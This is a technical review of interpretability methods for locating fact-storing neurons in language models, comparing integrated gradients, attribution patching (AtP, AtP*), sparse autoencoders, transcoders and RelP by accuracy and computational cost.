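In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT's feed-forward neurons, 3,072 in each of 12 layers, for those that express a given fact. They gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as the name of Ireland's capital, and scored the neurons at the position of that word.

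Their score uses gradients. The gradient for a neuron is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes as the neuron's coefficient changes. Because that rate can vary a lot, integrated gradients average it over a path from zero to the actual coefficient $\bar m$:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m)}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's coefficient is $m$. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

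For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar m) - P(0)$, the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Computing it one neuron at a time would therefore take more computation than ordinary ablation and give the same answer. The method saves time only if many neurons are varied together, since a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Dai and colleagues probably did this, because separate calculations for every neuron would have taken 6.6 million passes for a fact with nine prompts, and they report an average of 13.3 seconds. The scores then add up to the joint effect of the neurons varied together, so a neuron's score can differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

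For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum and recurred across most rephrasings of the question. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered the probability by only 1.5%, which is consistent with the coefficient's poor result in the eight-score comparison.

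The position they searched may explain part of the layer result. A neuron that responds to "Ireland" at that word's position can't appear in their list, even if the answer depends on that neuron.

### Query-relevant neurons in Llama and Mistral

Lihu Chen and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. To study answers longer than one token, they turned each question into a multiple-choice question and scored neurons by their effect on the correct option letter. They then gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions and removed any that appeared in more than 30% of the lists.

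In Llama-2-7B, the remaining neurons were mainly in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30. The discarded "common neurons" tended to be in the top layer and favoured punctuation, frequent words and option letters.

A neuron that raises "B" when the answer is B is a value neuron by the definition used here. The filter therefore probably removed some of the neurons that wrote the answer and kept more of those that supplied information about the subject. That would fit the finding that the middle-layer neurons had no clear meaning when projected into the vocabulary. But Lihu Chen and colleagues didn't check whether these neurons activated later ones, so the evidence doesn't show that they are query neurons.

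They did check for specificity, which Yu and Ananiadou did not do when they ablated value and query neurons. They divided the average change in probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones. When they set the neurons to zero, the ratio was 36.0 for questions grouped by language and 5.6 for questions grouped by school subject. With an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.0. A high ratio doesn't imply a large effect, though. Changing the neurons' activations flipped an answer between right and wrong in at most 25% of cases.

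### What a gradient adds together

We can see how gradients mix the two roles by writing out the gradient for one feed-forward neuron $j$. Let $L$ be the log probability of the target. If we consider only feed-forward neurons at the last position and hold attention and normalisation fixed, then

$$m_j \frac{dL}{dm_j} = \underbrace{m_j\,(v_j \cdot g)}_{\text{direct}} + \sum_k \underbrace{m_j\,(s_k \cdot v_j)}_{\text{query score}}\; f'(s_k \cdot x_k)\, \frac{dL}{dm_k}$$

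where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the final residual vector and $k$ runs over the neurons in later layers. The direct term estimates what the neuron contributes as a value neuron. The sum takes its query score for every later neuron, then multiplies it by how responsive that neuron is and how much it affects the answer.

The sum includes later neurons that lower the target's probability. A gradient therefore counts the effect of weakening those neurons, but the search from the top value neurons misses it. But the total doesn't separate direct from indirect effects. A score of 0.5 could be entirely direct, entirely indirect, or a direct effect of 2 plus an indirect effect of −1.5.

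Separating a neuron's direct and indirect effects takes little extra computation. The vector $g$ is the same for every neuron, so the direct term takes only one inner product per neuron. Subtracting this term from the total gives an estimate of the neuron's indirect effect through all later components, without requiring a list of value neurons.

### How much the methods cost

Yu and Ananiadou argue that gradient and causal methods are hard to apply to the millions of neurons in a large model because they take so much computation. This is true of ablating neurons one at a time. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as separate. Testing them all this way would take 2.7 billion runs for that one prompt.

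The argument is much weaker for gradients. Lihu Chen and colleagues took an average of two minutes per question to score the feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7B with integrated gradients, using three prompts and three V100 graphics cards. Attribution patching, described below, needs far fewer passes through the model.

The log probability increase also takes more computation than the phrase "one run" suggests. The exact score requires each neuron's logits for the whole vocabulary, which is 32,000 tokens in Llama-7B. Projecting all 483,328 subvalues takes about as much arithmetic as 1,600 runs on a six-token prompt. The projections can be computed once and reused, but this requires storing about 15 billion numbers.

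When a neuron's output is small, its score can be approximated with much less computation as the logit it adds to the target token minus the probability-weighted average of the logits it adds to all tokens. This is the inner product of the neuron's output and a single vector, the gradient of the target's log probability if the model stopped at that layer. The approximation is therefore a gradient method that ignores later layers, and the choice between it and a full gradient should depend on whether one wants to include indirect effects rather than on the amount of computation.

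### Attribution patching

Attribution patching compares a neuron's activations on two prompts. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the clean prompt asks for Barcelona's country and the other asks for Beijing's. Activation patching would copy a neuron's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and measure how the prediction of "Spain" changes. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates this change without another run:

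$$\hat I(n) = \bigl(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\bigr)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log probability of "Spain". If the neuron's activation is 3 for Barcelona and 1 for Beijing, and the gradient is −0.2, the estimated change in $\mathcal{L}$ is (1 − 3) × (−0.2) = 0.4. Patching this neuron should therefore lower the log probability of "Spain" by about 0.4. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron at every position.

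The second prompt determines which neurons score highly. A neuron that responds equally to both cities gets a score near zero, even if the model depends on it. The general neurons at the start token, which did a lot of damage in the gender-bias experiments, would score exactly zero because their activations there are the same on both prompts.

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for AtP to miss an important component. One is saturation, which mainly affects the queries and keys that determine attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the raw attention score of one is 10 higher than the other's. That position gets 99.995% of the attention, and the gradient of its share with respect to its score is almost zero. If patching lowers its score by 12, its share falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, but the estimate from the gradient is a drop of only 0.05 points.

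The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01, and the neuron looks a tenth as important as it is.

The refined method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the computation after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the neuron's own layer. Blocking the layer that carries the −0.90 would reveal the direct effect of 1.00, so the neuron would move up the ranking. This fix takes up to one extra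 backward pass for each layer.

They tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many passes each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them by actual patching. AtP did better than all the alternatives they tried, including patching random subsets or blocks of components, and AtP\* did better still. For neurons, they suggest AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and ordinary AtP when averaging over many, because cancellation tends to differ between prompts.

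Some of the missed neurons show how much the two roles can differ. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, the cancellation fix recovered three neurons that AtP had badly underestimated. Their direct effects were 12.2, 5.35 and 0 times their total effects. Ranking neurons by direct effect would place the first much higher than activation patching would, and would miss the third completely. The median ratio of direct to total effect across all neurons was 0, partly because neurons at earlier positions have no direct effect.

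Kramár and colleagues assessed how well the methods ranked components, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. They recommend confirming the top candidates by patching, which removes false positives but can't recover important neurons that the first step ranked too low.

Yu and Ananiadou tested the log probability increase only against other scores that need one run, so their results don't show whether it selects better neurons than integrated gradients or AtP. A comparison would have to define "better", because ablation would favour the gradient methods, which estimate the total effects that ablation measures. A fairer test would compare a combined list of value and query neurons with the same number of top neurons from AtP, and check direct effects separately.

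### Query localization

Methods for finding knowledge neurons usually rely on the assumption that the same few neurons express a fact however the question is phrased. Yuheng Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They located the neurons for several phrasings of each question and calculated the consistency, which is the share of those neurons that appeared for more than one phrasing. If the phrasings yield ten different neurons and two of them recur, the consistency is 0.2.

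With a fixed threshold, all three localisation methods failed to find a stable set of neurons across phrasings for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. The threshold was lenient, since even the facts that passed had an average consistency of only 0.16 to 0.25. But all three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so some of the disagreement between phrasings could come from errors the methods share.

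Editing gave similar results. In Llama 3, Yuheng Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found for one phrasing of a fact and measured how well the erasure carried over to its other phrasings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

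They also tested whether attention controls which knowledge neurons fire. For a given phrasing of a question, they lowered or raised the unusually high attention scores. This changed the activations of that phrasing's knowledge neurons much more than those of random neurons or of the knowledge neurons for other phrasings. Lowering the scores also reduced the probability of the answer. They use the term query localization for the view that the knowledge neurons depend on how the question is phrased and that attention selects them.

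The result fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding that medium-deep attention layers activate feed-forward value neurons. It also suggests that the query score misses something important by holding attention weights fixed. The experiment doesn't show which upstream neurons set the attention scores. A comparison with other equally active neurons would help show whether attention acts selectively on knowledge neurons.

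The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to about whether facts have stable neurons. Integrated gradients scores both roles together, so its results for "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is" could differ because the phrasings use different query neurons, even if they share many value neurons. Naganna and colleagues found a core of late neurons shared across three arithmetic formats. Applying the two scores separately to each phrasing would show whether phrasings of the same fact also share a core.

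### Features in place of neurons

So far, the methods have all taken the neuron as the unit. A neuron that promotes both "Jazz" and "hockey" may be a poor unit of explanation, so many researchers train a separate network to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an internal vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $a$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

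$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder uses similar equations but takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. It replaces the layer's neurons with features that should be easier to interpret.

Both scores also apply to transcoders, because each feature has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that works like a subkey and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that works like a subvalue. The value score is the log probability increase from a feature's output, and the query score is the inner product between an upstream feature's output and a later feature's encoder row. SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs are less convenient for query scores, because upstream signals must pass through the original neurons before they reach the SAE.

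In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason to use features. They made a classifier generalise better by removing features that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, which is possible only if people can understand the units. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also argues for using features rather than neurons, in this case to study facts. It uses a version of integrated gradients to choose the neurons it compares with features.

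*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether features are easier to interpret. The table shows some of its results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

| | All neurons | Ten most active neurons per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original variance preserved | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Automatic interpretation score | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
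| Separation of misleadingly linked concepts | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Units a person could interpret, out of 50 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 27 |

For the automatic score, a language model describes what activates a unit and then uses the description to predict where the unit will fire on new text. SAEs scored slightly higher than neurons, but the gap nearly disappeared when the test counted only the ten most active neurons for each token. The transcoder did best in the human ratings, all made by one of the researchers, but many of its features responded only to surface patterns such as a particular word.

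The results favour neurons less clearly than the title suggests. Neurons scored 0.71 on automatic interpretation, only slightly above the 0.68 scored by a randomly initialised version of the model. SAEs were also better than neurons at separating concepts that often occur together in the data, such as gender and profession, though the researchers found this measure unstable.

One clear advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. The SAE failed to reproduce 30% of the variance in the vectors it was trained on, and some of what it left out may affect the prediction. The paper also compared the directions that neurons and transcoder features write. Only 3% of the transcoder's features closely matched a neuron, and 66% resembled none. The comparison can't show whether the transcoder separated concepts that the neurons mix together or found patterns the layer doesn't use.

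### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers often prefer features for tracing circuits because they expect a circuit of neurons to be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Those comparisons used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output instead of the coefficients of its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the coefficients made circuits about 100 times smaller.

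Their main test uses sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They kept a chosen set of neurons (the circuit) active, replaced all other feed-forward neurons' activations with their averages, and measured the gap between the two verbs' logits. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit active, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, which should bring the gap close to 0 if the circuit is complete.

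About 200 of the model's nearly 459,000 feed-forward neurons came close to perfect on both measures. That circuit is as small as the ones found with SAE features. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, so the result doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough to recall facts.

They chose the neurons with a gradient method called RelP. It treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each activation function as fixed, then calculates gradients through the simplified model in one backward pass. When two quantities are multiplied, as in Llama's gated neurons, it splits the credit equally between them. In the earlier example of a gated neuron with a coefficient of 3.93, this rule gives upstream output D a share of 4.42 and E −0.49. The shares add up to exactly 3.93, but E still appears to lower the coefficient slightly, even though removing E would lower it by 2.47.

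RelP can also calculate how strongly one neuron affects a particular later neuron. This measure is close to a query score and shares its main weakness, because RelP also fixes the attention weights. The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 trace circuits through a similar simplified model, but use features from cross-layer transcoders instead of neurons. Each of these features can write to several later layers.

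Arora and colleagues repeated a case study from that line of work using only neurons. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, so it must first identify the state. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by changing these neurons' activations. The neurons that identify the state probably act as query neurons for the capital, since the answer depends on them but isn't the state itself.

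### Input and output features

When researchers steer a model by changing a feature's activation, a related distinction between input features and output features matters. Input features respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, while output features have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature most, so they describe what the feature responds to. A feature labelled "basketball" may therefore not make the model write about basketball.

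The October 2025 comparison of neurons and SAEs illustrates this gap. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic descriptions predicted the activations of neurons and features fairly well. But when the researchers tried to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's continent, the average success scores were only 0.012 for neurons, 0.010 for transcoder features and 0.002 for SAE features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these scores are averaged over whole sets, a few individual features could still be good for steering.

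Output features resemble value neurons, although some may affect the text only through later layers. Input features resemble query neurons less closely, because a feature that recognises "France" but activates nothing relevant to the answer would be an input feature without playing the query role.

### Choosing a method

The log probability increase, or its inner-product approximation, is enough to find what writes a token. To find everything a prediction depends on, it is better to start with AtP, using a closely matched second prompt, and then patch the top candidates. Query scores or RelP can then show which of the neurons activate which others. The table gives the number of passes each method needs per prompt or pair of prompts.

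| Method | Passes needed | Role detected | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability increase | One forward, plus vocabulary projections | Value | Ignores effects through later layers |
| Query score | The same forward pass, plus inner products | Query, for chosen value neurons | Holds attention weights fixed |
| Ablation of single neurons | One forward per neuron | Both, combined | Later layers may compensate |
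| Integrated gradients | Typically 10 to 20 forward and backward for each group of neurons varied together | Both, combined | Scores depend on which neurons vary together |
| AtP | Two forward, one backward | Both, combined | Misses neurons through saturation or cancellation |
| AtP\* | AtP plus less than two forward, and up to one backward per layer | Both, combined | Can still miss some important neurons |
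| RelP | One or two forward, one backward | Both, with links between neurons | Holds attention weights fixed |
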